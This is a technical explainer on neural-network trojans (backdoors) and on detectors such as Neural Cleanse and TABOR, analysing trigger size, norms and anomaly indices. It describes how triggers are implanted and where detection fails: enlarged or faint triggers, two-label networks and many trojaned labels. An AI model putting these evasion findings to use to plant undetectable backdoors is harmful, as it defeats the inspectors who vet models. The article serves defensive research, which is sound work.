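# Trigger size and minimal perturbation norm as measures of severity in neural trojan detection

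## What trigger size can mean

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a colour filter over a photograph, or an odd phrase in a document. On all other inputs the network works normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary data sees nothing wrong. One family of detectors searches for the smallest change to an input that flips the network's output, and treats an unusually small change as the sign of a trojan. Whether a trigger's size also indicates how serious a trojan is, or how hard it will be to find, depends first on which measure of size is used.

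The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which added doctored pictures to the training data of a network that finds and classifies US road signs. The pictures showed stop signs with a yellow square about as big as a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the doctored pictures, so a buyer who tested it only on clean pictures would have had no reason to reject it. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

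The 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines it as accuracy on a test set built by adding the trigger to inputs from every class except the attacker's target and labelling them all as the target. This test set suits a universal trigger, which works on inputs of every class. For a class-conditional trigger, which works only on inputs from chosen source classes, the test set should contain only those classes.

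A class-conditional trojan takes some extra care to build, because a network can learn to label any image with the sticker "speed limit", whatever its class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how TrojAI, a US research programme on trojan detection, prevented this. The engineers also pasted the trigger onto images of other classes and kept those images' correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of sticker and source class.

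### Implanted size, recovered norm and harm

The implanted trigger size is the size of the trigger that the attacker trained into the model, such as the area of a patch, the number of words in a phrase, or the number of altered features in a file. The attacker knows this size, as does anyone who builds trojaned models for a test, but an inspector who receives a model from a stranger does not.

The inspector can compute a recovered norm using trigger inversion. This method searches, usually by gradient optimisation, for an input change that makes the model give a chosen output. The change it finds is the recovered trigger, and the size of that change under a stated measure is the recovered norm. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential detector, runs this search for every label and compares the results.

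A recovered trigger may differ considerably from the implanted one, since the search accepts any change that causes the misclassification. The search may also find a trigger that no attacker planted. Networks without trojans still have adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to cause a mistake, and Reese and colleagues warn that these behave very much like trojans. A patch that causes strong misclassification could therefore be either a trojan trigger or an adversarial example.

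Neither of these sizes measures the harm done when the trojan fires, which depends on the output the attacker chose and on what people or machines then do with it. In a second attack, Gu and colleagues kept the same yellow square but changed the payload, so that a triggered sign of any kind received a random wrong label. The network's accuracy on triggered pictures fell to 1.3%. In TrojAI's object-detection models, a patch could make the network miss an object, report one that was not there, misplace an object's outline or mislabel it. In one test image, a patch hides a single zebra. A military patch of the same area could make a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians treat anyone wearing it as a civilian, a more serious case described in IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme page of the US intelligence research agency that funded the work.

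Size does not determine how reliably a trojan fires, either. Gu and colleagues also tried pictures of a bomb and a flower, each roughly the same size as the yellow square, and these worked on 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs. The gap of about four points from the yellow square may be partly due to chance, and three stickers of one size cannot show how success changes with size. Their experiment on handwritten digits is stronger evidence. The trigger was one bright pixel, the smallest trigger an image can hold, in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Across all 90 pairings of source and target digit, the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

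### Why inspectors want a size index

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft parts have a size index that works, and their practice shows how much such an index requires. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on testing inspection methods, separates the physical size of a flaw, *a*, from the signal the instrument returns, *â* ("a-hat"). The probability of detection, POD(*a*), is the fraction of flaws of size *a* that an inspection should find.

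Engineers estimate that curve by inspecting specimens with cracks of known size, recording either hits and misses or signal strength, and fitting a curve to the results. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, part of an online handbook on aircraft design, describes two crack sizes that engineers read from the curve. Detection reaches 90% at *a*90, and *a*90/95 is the upper 95% confidence bound on the estimate of *a*90. The Department of Defense stresses that the purpose is to find the largest crack an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can detect. It adds that a detection curve is of little use if the method also raises too many false alarms on sound parts.

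Crack size earns its place because it also bears on failure. In AFGROW's *Failure Criteria*, the strength that remains in a cracked structure is

$$\sigma_{res} = \frac{K_c}{f(a)}$$

where $K_c$ is the material's resistance to fracture and $f(a)$ depends on the crack and the structure around it. Remaining strength falls steadily as the crack lengthens, and the part breaks when it drops to the highest stress that the part meets in service. The critical length therefore varies with material, shape and load, but for a given part a longer crack is a worse one. This lets one number pass from the inspection bench to the safety calculation. As Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains, designers assume that flaws of size *a*90/95 are present even when an inspection finds nothing, and work out whether the structure would tolerate them.

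For trojans, implanted trigger size corresponds to *a*, the recovered norm to *â*, and harm to fracture. The comparison fails for harm because nobody has a counterpart of the strength equation that predicts the consequences of a misread sign from the area of a sticker, and the two attacks with one yellow square suggest that none exists. The comparison still holds for detectability, since a researcher can plot a detector's success against implanted trigger size and see whether the curve rises, falls or does neither.

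Even among cracks, larger ones are not always easier to detect. Iowa State University notes that a very large flaw can lose the dye meant to reveal it, and that *a*90/95 holds only for the procedure, material and laboratory that produced it. The Department of Defense also says that size must be measurable without ambiguity and that flaws of the same measured size should produce similar signals. Triggers have trouble meeting either condition.

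### Four norms and two triggers

The usual way to measure a change to an image is to list the change at each pixel, $v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_n$, and reduce the list to one number with a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With *p* = 2 it is the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. L-infinity is the largest change at any single pixel. L0 is the number of pixels that change at all, however much or little. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)

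An attacker could add either of two triggers to a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first is a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black area, which changes nine pixels by 1 each. The second brightens every pixel by 2/255, or about 0.0078, which is two steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels and too small to see. It changes all 1,024 pixels, assuming none is already too bright to take the increase.

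| Norm | White 3 by 3 patch | Shift of 2/255 everywhere | Smaller trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9 | 1,024 | patch |
| L1 | 9 | about 8.0 | shift |
| L2 | 3 | about 0.25 | shift |
| L-infinity | 1 | about 0.008 | shift |

Which trigger is smaller depends on the norm. The shift is more than a hundred times as large as the patch under L0, but less than a hundredth as large under L-infinity. Under L1 the shift is only slightly smaller, and increasing it to 3/255 would give it a norm of about 12, larger than the patch's. Under L2 the shift would have to grow to almost 24/255 to match the patch.

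Some trojan triggers cover the whole image. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes a traffic-sign network whose trigger is a sinusoidal pattern over the entire image. When the pattern was present, the network misclassified signs from several other classes as the 50 speed limit. TrojAI's filter triggers, which the programme called Instagram triggers, change the colour of a whole photograph. A detector that looks for a compact patch is looking for the wrong kind of trigger in both cases, because the L0 size of these triggers is close to the maximum.

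The norms also depend on details that are easy to overlook. If the white patch is on a mid-grey area instead of a black one, its L1, L2 and L-infinity norms halve while L0 stays at 9, so the same patch has different norms on different images. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the original patch would have an L2 norm of 765. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, whereas other researchers count each value separately, which can triple L0. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best norm because none matches human perception perfectly.

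The size of a change to an image helps predict whether a detector of adversarial images will catch it, but a detector can still catch one change and miss another of nearly the same size. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested two such detectors on 18,062 images made with ten attack methods. Two of the images had L2 norms of 10.72 and 10.73, the same L0, and nearly the same L1 and L-infinity, yet both detectors caught one and missed the other. Across the whole collection, a classifier given only one norm of an image predicted a detector's output with an accuracy of between 0.70 and 0.84, with L0 the least informative. A wider set of image measures raised the accuracy to about 0.94. These detectors examine inputs, and none of the images involved a trojan, so the result does not carry over directly to trigger inversion.

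### Scoring detectors, and TrojAI

A trojan detector usually gives each model a score or a probability that it contains a trojan. Researchers mainly grade these outputs with AUC and cross-entropy. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Cross-entropy grades the probabilities themselves. If the detector gives a model probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* if the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. Cross-entropy is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a cross-entropy of 0.69. The penalty for giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 is 2.3, and the penalty for giving it a probability of 1 is infinite.

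AUC and cross-entropy can disagree badly. A detector that gave every trojaned model 0.52 and every clean model 0.51 would have a perfect AUC, but on an even mix its cross-entropy would be 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main score, and Reese and colleagues recount that early detectors were often right about which models had trojans but poor at stating probabilities. Teams spent their time on calibration and learned to clip extreme answers, and the programme eventually moved to AUC. An inspector cannot use AUC alone to choose an alarm threshold or predict how many false alarms will follow. Both scores also summarise a whole collection of models in one figure, so plotting either score against trigger size requires knowing which trigger is in which model.

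TrojAI supplied such collections. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and began it in 2020 to produce software that could check a finished model for trojans before deployment. It added trojan removal in 2022, and the final report appeared in January 2026. For a series of rounds covering images, text, malware and game-playing agents, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. Contestants received a public set of models to train on and submitted their detectors as software packages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these on models that the contestants never saw and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The test teams knew every trigger they had planted, so researchers can compare detection by trigger size and type. The teams also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that detectors would not mistake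 a bad network for a trojaned one, but false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme.

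## Neural Cleanse: flagging the label with the smallest trigger

In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed using the recovered norm as a test for trojans. The test computes the norm for every label a network can output and looks for one label whose norm is far below the rest. It requires the trained network, some correctly labelled clean images and a graphics processor, but no example of the trigger. It assumes that most labels have no trojan, because it compares each label's norm with the others.

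The argument behind it is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. In a clean network, a single change that pushes every other kind of sign into the "speed limit" region should have to be large, because stop signs and no-entry signs start from different places and the change must override the features of each. In a trojaned network the attacker has built a shortcut, and one small sticker carries all of them across. Let $|T_t|$ be the size of a trigger for target label $t$, and let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network give label $t$ to any input. Wang and colleagues then expect

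$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left-hand inequality is true almost by definition. The trigger is a change that sends every input to $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. This is only an upper limit, and the recovered trigger may be much smaller than the implanted one. The right-hand inequality is an empirical assumption that the trigger is far smaller than the change needed to reach any clean label. It holds if attackers keep their triggers small to escape notice and if clean labels are hard to reach, but the definition of a trojan guarantees neither. A natural trigger, for example, is a small change that reaches a label nobody trojaned.

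### One search per label

To search for a trigger, the method needs a way to describe a patch of any shape and colour with numbers that an optimiser can adjust. It uses a pattern $\Delta$, which is an array of colours as big as the image, and a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for each colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

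The pattern replaces the pixel where the mask is 1, and the original pixel stays where the mask is 0. At 0.25, the result is one quarter pattern and three quarters original. An ordinary sticker has a mask of only ones and zeros, but the method allows values in between because a gradient-based optimiser has to change each value by small amounts.

Neural Cleanse compares triggers by the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the mask's values. This differs from the L1 norm of the pixel changes because the mask records what share of each pixel the pattern replaces, not how much the colour changes. A solid white patch of 3 by 3 pixels therefore has a mask norm of 9 on both a black area and a grey one. Faint, wide triggers are still a problem because their mask norms can be large. A pattern laid over a whole 32 by 32 image at 10% opacity has a mask norm of about 102, roughly the same as a solid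 patch of 10 by 10 pixels.

For a given target label $y_t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images $x$. Here $A(x, m, \Delta)$ is the altered image, $f$ is the network's prediction, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the target label. The second term falls as the mask shrinks, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. If $\lambda$ is too low the search returns a needlessly large mask, and if it is too high the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working.

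No single weight suits every label, so the method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the success rate above 99%. The released search code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) starts $\lambda$ at zero so that the optimiser can first find any trigger that works, however large. After ten successive steps at 99% or better, the code switches the penalty on. It then multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 after every ten successive steps at or above 99%, and divides it by $1.5^{1.5}$ (about 1.84) after every ten successive steps below 99%. (A comment in the code gives the square root instead.) The code keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%. By default, it stops once $\lambda$ has moved both up and down and twenty steps have passed without shrinking the best mask by more than 1%.

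The recovered norm is therefore the norm of the smallest mask that one run of this procedure found, and a smaller mask may exist. The 99% requirement also loosens the left-hand inequality, which assumes a trigger that works every time. The attacker's trigger in the paper's traffic-sign network worked on 97.4% of images, so it would probably have failed the 99% requirement.

The inspector has to repeat the search for every label. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all of them together took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. For the largest networks in the paper, all the searches could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues also tried a faster version, in which they stopped every search early and finished it only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random. On the face network, this took 1.3 hours and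 gave almost the same result.

Detecting a class-conditional trigger takes far more searches. Even if a tiny change works on the attacker's chosen source class, the smallest change that works on every class may be large, so the inspector has to search each source-target pair separately. With 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches. Wang and colleagues tried this on one handwritten-digit network with a single trojaned pair and found the trojan.

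### From norms to an anomaly index

The searches give the inspector one norm per label, and Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) to judge whether the smallest is suspiciously small. To compute the MAD, the inspector finds each norm's distance from the median norm, then takes the median of those distances. The MAD works better here than the standard deviation because one or two extreme values barely change it, while the trojaned label's extreme norm would inflate the standard deviation used to judge that label.

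In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. Dividing the MAD by 0.6745, which is the same as multiplying it by 1.4826, therefore turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation, as Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, set out. The anomaly index of a label with norm $L$ is its distance from the median in these units:

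$$\text{index} = \frac{|L - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

In one run on a trojaned traffic-sign network with 43 labels, the median norm was 64.47 and the MAD, after multiplying by 1.4826, was 13.24. Label 33 had a norm of 16.12, so its index was (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. Neural Cleanse flags a label when its index is above 2, which in this network means a norm below about 38. Only label 33 had a norm that low.

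A label with a norm of 112.8, equally far above the median, would also score 3.65. Neural Cleanse ignores outliers on that side because a large norm means only that other inputs are hard to push into the label, and a trojan has the opposite effect.

Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that any value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure comes from the normal distribution and should not be taken literally. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the norms of a clean network were independent draws from such a distribution, a network with 43 labels would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and a network with 1,283 labels would average 29. The clean face network with 1,283 labels produced none, so its norms cannot have been normally distributed. Wang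 and colleagues also note that the distribution is asymmetric and cannot go below zero. The threshold of 2 is best read as a rule of thumb that separated the clean networks from the trojaned ones in their tests. An index of 3 does not mean that a network is 99.7% likely to have a trojan, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way.

### Why few labels weaken the index

The index breaks down completely for a network with two labels, as Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved. Call the two norms $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $t_1$ the smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both lie at a distance of $(t_2 - t_1)/2$ from it, and the median of two equal distances is that same distance. The smaller norm then gets

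$$\text{index} = \frac{(t_2 - t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2 - t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

When a network has only two labels, the trigger norms cancel out of the anomaly index. Recovered triggers of 1 and 1,000 pixels give an index of 0.67, and so do triggers of 500 and 501. Since this is below the threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse never flags a two-label network, trojaned or clean. It would not flag IARPA's classifier of soldiers and civilians, however small the patch that caused the misclassification.

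With three labels the index does respond to the norms, but the outcome depends more on how close the two clean labels' norms happen to be than on the trigger. The median is the middle norm, so the MAD is the smaller of the gaps between it and the other two. Suppose the clean labels have norms of 60 and 62 and the trojaned label has a norm of 50. The MAD is 2 and the trojaned label's index is 10 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 3.4, which is high enough to flag it. Three clean labels with those norms would also produce a flag. Now suppose the clean labels have norms of 60 and 85. The MAD is 25 for any trojaned norm below 35, and even a trojaned label with a norm of 1 gets an index of only 1.6.

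The estimate becomes steadier gradually as the number of labels grows. Simulations by Park and colleagues confirmed that the scaled MAD is seriously biased in small samples. For two values from a normal distribution, it is about 16% too low on average, while by their fitted formula, the shortfall is below 1% for samples of more than 100. Underestimating the spread inflates the index, so the bias leads to false alarms.

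Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, trace the weakness to having too few clean labels to compare against. Neural Cleanse produces one number per label, so a ten-label network with one trojan has nine numbers from clean labels, while a two-label network has only one. Their alternative judges each label separately, without using size. For each clean image, it finds a smallest change that flips the network's output, then measures the share of other images that the same change also flips. It reports a trojan if the average share is above one half. Using the mask-and-pattern search from Neural Cleanse on two-label networks, they detected 103 of 105 networks with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. Neural Cleanse therefore fails on two-label networks because it compares sizes, even though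 its search still finds something useful.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks. They built four with BadNets, adding a white square to the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images. The square covered 1% to 2% of the image. The other two came from the creators of Trojan Attack, a method that designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly and does not need the original training data. One of their triggers was a square and the other was a watermark of text and a symbol. Each covered 7% of the image.

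| Network | Labels | Image size | Implanted size (pixels) | Attack success rate | Recovered norm | Recovered / implanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 99.9% | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 97.4% | 14.7 | 92% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 25 | 97.2% | 22.8 | 91% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 224 × 224 | 576 | 97.0% | 171.1 | 30% |
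| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 99.9% | 311.2 | 9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 97.6% | 574.2 | 16% |

All six trojaned networks had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The trojaned label always had the smallest norm in its network. The test also flagged some clean labels in addition to the true target, 23 in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues regard these as useful warnings about vulnerable labels, and they occurred only in trojaned networks. Searching with half of the test images instead of the training images separated trojaned from clean networks just as well. This was a strong result for 2019, though six trojaned networks are few, and four of them had the same white square as their trigger.

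The recovered norms in the last column of the table are nearly adequate proxies for implanted trigger size in the case of the three small squares, but not for the two Trojan Attack networks. The implanted triggers in those two networks differ in area by about 3%, yet one recovered norm is almost twice the other. The recovered triggers also appear in a different part of the image and look nothing like the originals. Wang and colleagues suggest that Trojan Attack disturbs many neurons besides its targets, so a wide range of patterns sets off the trojan, and the search finds the most compact of them.

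The difference matters for repair as well. In the Trojan Square network, Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to identify the neurons behind the trojan and disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, while the attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. (Retraining the network on correctly labelled images that contained the recovered trigger worked much better, and brought the original trigger down to 3.7%.)

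### Enlarged triggers

The shortcut argument implies that a large enough trigger should escape detection. Wang and colleagues tested this on traffic signs by enlarging the white square from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 by 16 (25%). The recovered norm grew with the implanted square. Beyond 14 by 14 (about 19%), the norm was within the range of the clean labels' norms, and the index fell below 2.

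Neural Cleanse is most likely to miss trojans with the largest triggers, whereas aircraft inspection generally finds longer cracks more easily. This result comes from one series of white squares on one dataset, but the inequality predicts the same trend. The method looks for a gap between the size of the trigger and the size of the perturbations needed for clean labels, and a larger trigger narrows that gap.

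The largest trigger the method can detect also varies by task. On YouTube Face, it caught triggers covering up to 39% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels, but on handwritten digits it caught them only up to 18%, or about 140 pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the clean labels. A network that distinguishes 1,283 faces needs a larger change before it assigns every image the same clean label, so a larger trigger can still look small by comparison. The method therefore missed a 256-pixel trigger in the traffic-sign network but caught one about four times as large in the face network.

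Wang and colleagues answer that a larger trigger is easier for people to see. That helps only if someone looks at the triggered image. An inspector who has only the network and some clean images never sees it, and in an automated system, other people may not see it either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find ways to make a large trigger inconspicuous, and they leave this problem to later work.

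Neural Cleanse also misses some small triggers. Qiu and colleagues ran the released code on four deeper architectures, each trained on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The triggers were plain white shapes covering 3.5% of the image, well within the range that the method had handled in 2019. The index flagged the trojaned network and cleared the clean one in only one of the eight pairings of architecture and dataset. It flagged both networks in two pairings and neither in the other five. The gap between trojaned and clean indices narrowed as the networks became deeper. Qiu and colleagues trained only one clean and one trojaned network for each pairing, but seven failures out of eight are hard to attribute to chance.

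The method also fails when every label has a compact trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) applied the search to ten-class networks with a clean-label trojan, which an attacker plants by altering training images without changing their correct labels. For every class, the search found a mask of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024 that worked on roughly 96% of images. The true target's mask was the sixth smallest in one network and the ninth smallest in the other, so it was not an outlier in either. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that the search also found highly successful triggers for every class in both clean and trojaned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

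### What the index ranks

Neural Cleanse ranks the labels of one network by how small a mask is enough to reach them. Its index measures how far the smallest mask is from the median, in units of that network's own spread. Because the median and spread differ between networks, an index of 5 in one network and 3 in another does not show that the first is more badly trojaned or that its trojan is easier to find.

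One reason is that the index has a maximum that differs between networks. A norm cannot be negative, so in the traffic-sign example no label could score above 64.47 / 13.24 = 4.87, however small its trigger. In a network with the same median but a scaled deviation of 35, the maximum would be 1.84, and the method could never flag a label. A trigger with a norm of 16.12 would score 3.65 in the first network and 1.38 in the second.

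The raw norms are no better as a common scale, because they grow with image size. Xiang and colleagues compared them across two-label networks trained on several datasets. The masks for 96 by 96 images were commonly larger than those for 32 by 32 images, for both trojaned and clean labels, and no single threshold worked for all the datasets. Within one dataset, with networks of the same design, raw norms did generally separate trojaned labels from clean ones, so an inspector who has clean reference networks for the same task can use the norm directly. Neural Cleanse assumes that the inspector has no such networks, so it uses the index instead. Dividing by the spread removes the effect of image size, since enlarging every norm fourfold leaves the index unchanged, but it also makes each label's score depend on all the other labels.

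The formula also doesn't account for which label the shortcut leads to or how many triggers lead there. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to respond to nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, that all led to the same label. A single run of the search recovered only one of them.

Adding trojans for other labels can even lower the index. When Wang and colleagues trojaned more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels, each with its own trigger, the outlier test had great difficulty detecting them. The search still found a smaller norm for every trojaned label than for any clean one, but there were enough trojaned labels to pull the median down and widen the spread, so none of them stood out. A network with more trojaned labels was therefore more likely to pass this test, even though its attacker could do more damage.

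## Faint, large and deformed triggers: changing the norm or the search

Neural Cleanse can miss a trojan because the sum of the mask is a poor measure of the trigger, because the optimiser fails to find the smallest mask, or because the trigger breaks an assumption of the test. The test assumes that a trigger is small, that it replaces a fixed set of pixels, and that it works on inputs from every class. Later methods replaced different parts of this design, and their results help show which part failed on each kind of trigger.

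### Faint changes spread over the image

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, set out to find triggers too faint for people to notice. They dropped the mask and searched for an array of changes, $v$, to add to every image. They also ran a separate search for each pair of source class $s$ and target class $t$:

$$\min_{v}\; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f([x+v]_c) = t\big] \ge \pi$$

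Here $D_s$ is a set of clean images of class $s$, $[\cdot]_c$ clips pixel values to the valid range, and $d$ is the L1 or L2 norm. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the network $f$ gives the label $t$. The constraint requires the change to flip at least a share $\pi$ of the images to $t$. Xiang and colleagues set $\pi$ to 80%.

A gradient method cannot optimize a count of flipped images, so the search follows the gradient that raises the average probability of the target label. It starts from no change and stops as soon as 80% of the images have flipped. The search has no size penalty, so the change stays small only because of this starting point and early stop.

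A network with ten classes needs 90 of these searches, while Neural Cleanse needs ten. But each of the 90 uses images from a single class, so each step takes a ninth of the computation. On one set of trojaned networks, the 90 searches took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, because flipping every class at once needed more steps.

The statistical test also differs. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each norm, so that a suspiciously small norm becomes a large number, and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to represent clean pairs. A trojan with one target class can affect at most $K-1$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs, where $K$ is the number of classes. They therefore leave the $K-1$ largest reciprocals out of the fit, and correct for having cut off the top of the distribution. If $G$ is the fitted cumulative distribution and $r_{\max}$ the largest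 reciprocal, the p-value is

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

This is the probability that the largest of all the reciprocals would be at least this large in a clean network. Xiang and colleagues report a trojan when $p$ is below 0.05. With 90 pairs, the smallest norm must be so low that a single clean pair would reach it less than 0.06% of the time. The exponent corrects for the number of comparisons, which Neural Cleanse's fixed threshold of 2 does not. When Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 90 reciprocals instead of leaving out the suspect pairs, they detected only about half of the trojaned networks.

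They tested the method on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 25 networks in each group. One trigger changed four pixels and had an L2 norm of 0.6. The other, a chessboard pattern over the whole image, had an L2 norm of 0.2. It raised half the pixels by about 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly more than one of the usual 256 grey levels.

| Networks flagged, out of 25 | Xiang and colleagues, L2 | Xiang and colleagues, L1 | Neural Cleanse, L1 | Neural Cleanse, L2 |
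|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 | 23 | 4 | 16 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The two chessboard rows show where Neural Cleanse went wrong. The pattern was equally faint in both groups, yet Neural Cleanse caught every network when the trigger worked on all nine other classes and only four when the attacker had trained it on one. The main fault was therefore the assumption of a universal trigger. The mask norm need not be an obstacle here, since a very faint pattern can have a small one. On a mid-grey image, a white pattern with mask values of about 0.01 would reproduce the chessboard, and 512 such values sum to about 5, less than the 9 of a solid 3 by 3 patch. Switching Neural Cleanse to the L2 norm did catch more of the one-class trojans, but it also raised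 the false alarms from four to seven. (Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with an 80% success requirement instead of the original 99%, so these figures may not match what the original settings would give.)

Xiang and colleagues also trained 25 networks on a chessboard trigger with an L2 norm of 1.2, six times as strong as before. The average norm for clean class pairs was 1.24, so this trigger was hardly smaller than the change needed to reach a clean label. The method still detected all 25 networks. It recovered fainter chessboards with a norm of about 0.10, a twelfth of the implanted size. A network trained on a strong pattern can also respond to a much weaker copy, and the search measures the weaker copy. An inspector therefore cannot predict from implanted size alone whether a test of this kind will succeed.

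The search for a fixed array to add to every image failed on a sticker trojan, because a sticker replaces the pixels beneath it and so changes each image differently. To fix this, Xiang and colleagues added the array to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the image. This version detected the sticker trojan and another whose trigger multiplied pixel values by 1.02. On the groups in the table, it caught 22, 25 and 25 networks with no false alarms. They say the method still does not suit visible objects, such as a tennis ball in a picture of a dog, whose norm may be far larger than the norm needed for any clean class pair.

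### Large and irregular patches

TABOR is the best-known revision of Neural Cleanse for visible patches. The first version of the paper, *TABOR* (2019), begins by cataloguing the wrong triggers that the mask-and-pattern search finds in traffic-sign networks. Some are very large, some are scattered specks, and some cover the sign itself. Even when the search finds the implanted trigger, the mask often extends past the trigger's edges.

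The 2019 version added a penalty for each problem. The first sums the L1 and L2 norms of the mask and of the colours outside it. The second sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and this sum is high for scattered specks. The third blanks out the masked area and penalises the mask if the network can no longer recognise the sign. The fourth shows the network the trigger alone and penalises it unless the network still gives the target label. These penalties rest partly on guesses about attackers, since the paper covers only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image.

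Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the version published in 2020, kept only the size penalty and moved the problem of spillover to a separate pruning step. After the first search finds a mask $M_t$ for label $t$, a second search looks for the smallest part of the triggered images that still produces that label. This gives a refined mask $\hat{M}_t$. The label's score is

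$$A_t = \log\frac{\lVert M_t\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{M}_t\rVert_1}{d^2} - \log(\text{acc}_t)$$

for images of $d$ by $d$ pixels, where $\text{acc}_t$ is the share of images that the recovered trigger flips. A low score is suspicious, and the method looks for outliers with the same median-based rule as Neural Cleanse.

The score depends on how much of a mask the pruning removes rather than on its original size. Suppose two labels of a 32 by 32 network both have masks with a norm of 60. For the first label, pruning leaves 50 and the trigger works every time, so the score is log(10/1,024), or −4.6. For the second, pruning leaves 10 and the trigger works on 80% of images, which gives −2.8. An index based on size alone would be the same for both labels, but TABOR gives the first a lower, more suspicious score because nearly all of its mask contributes to the trigger's effect.

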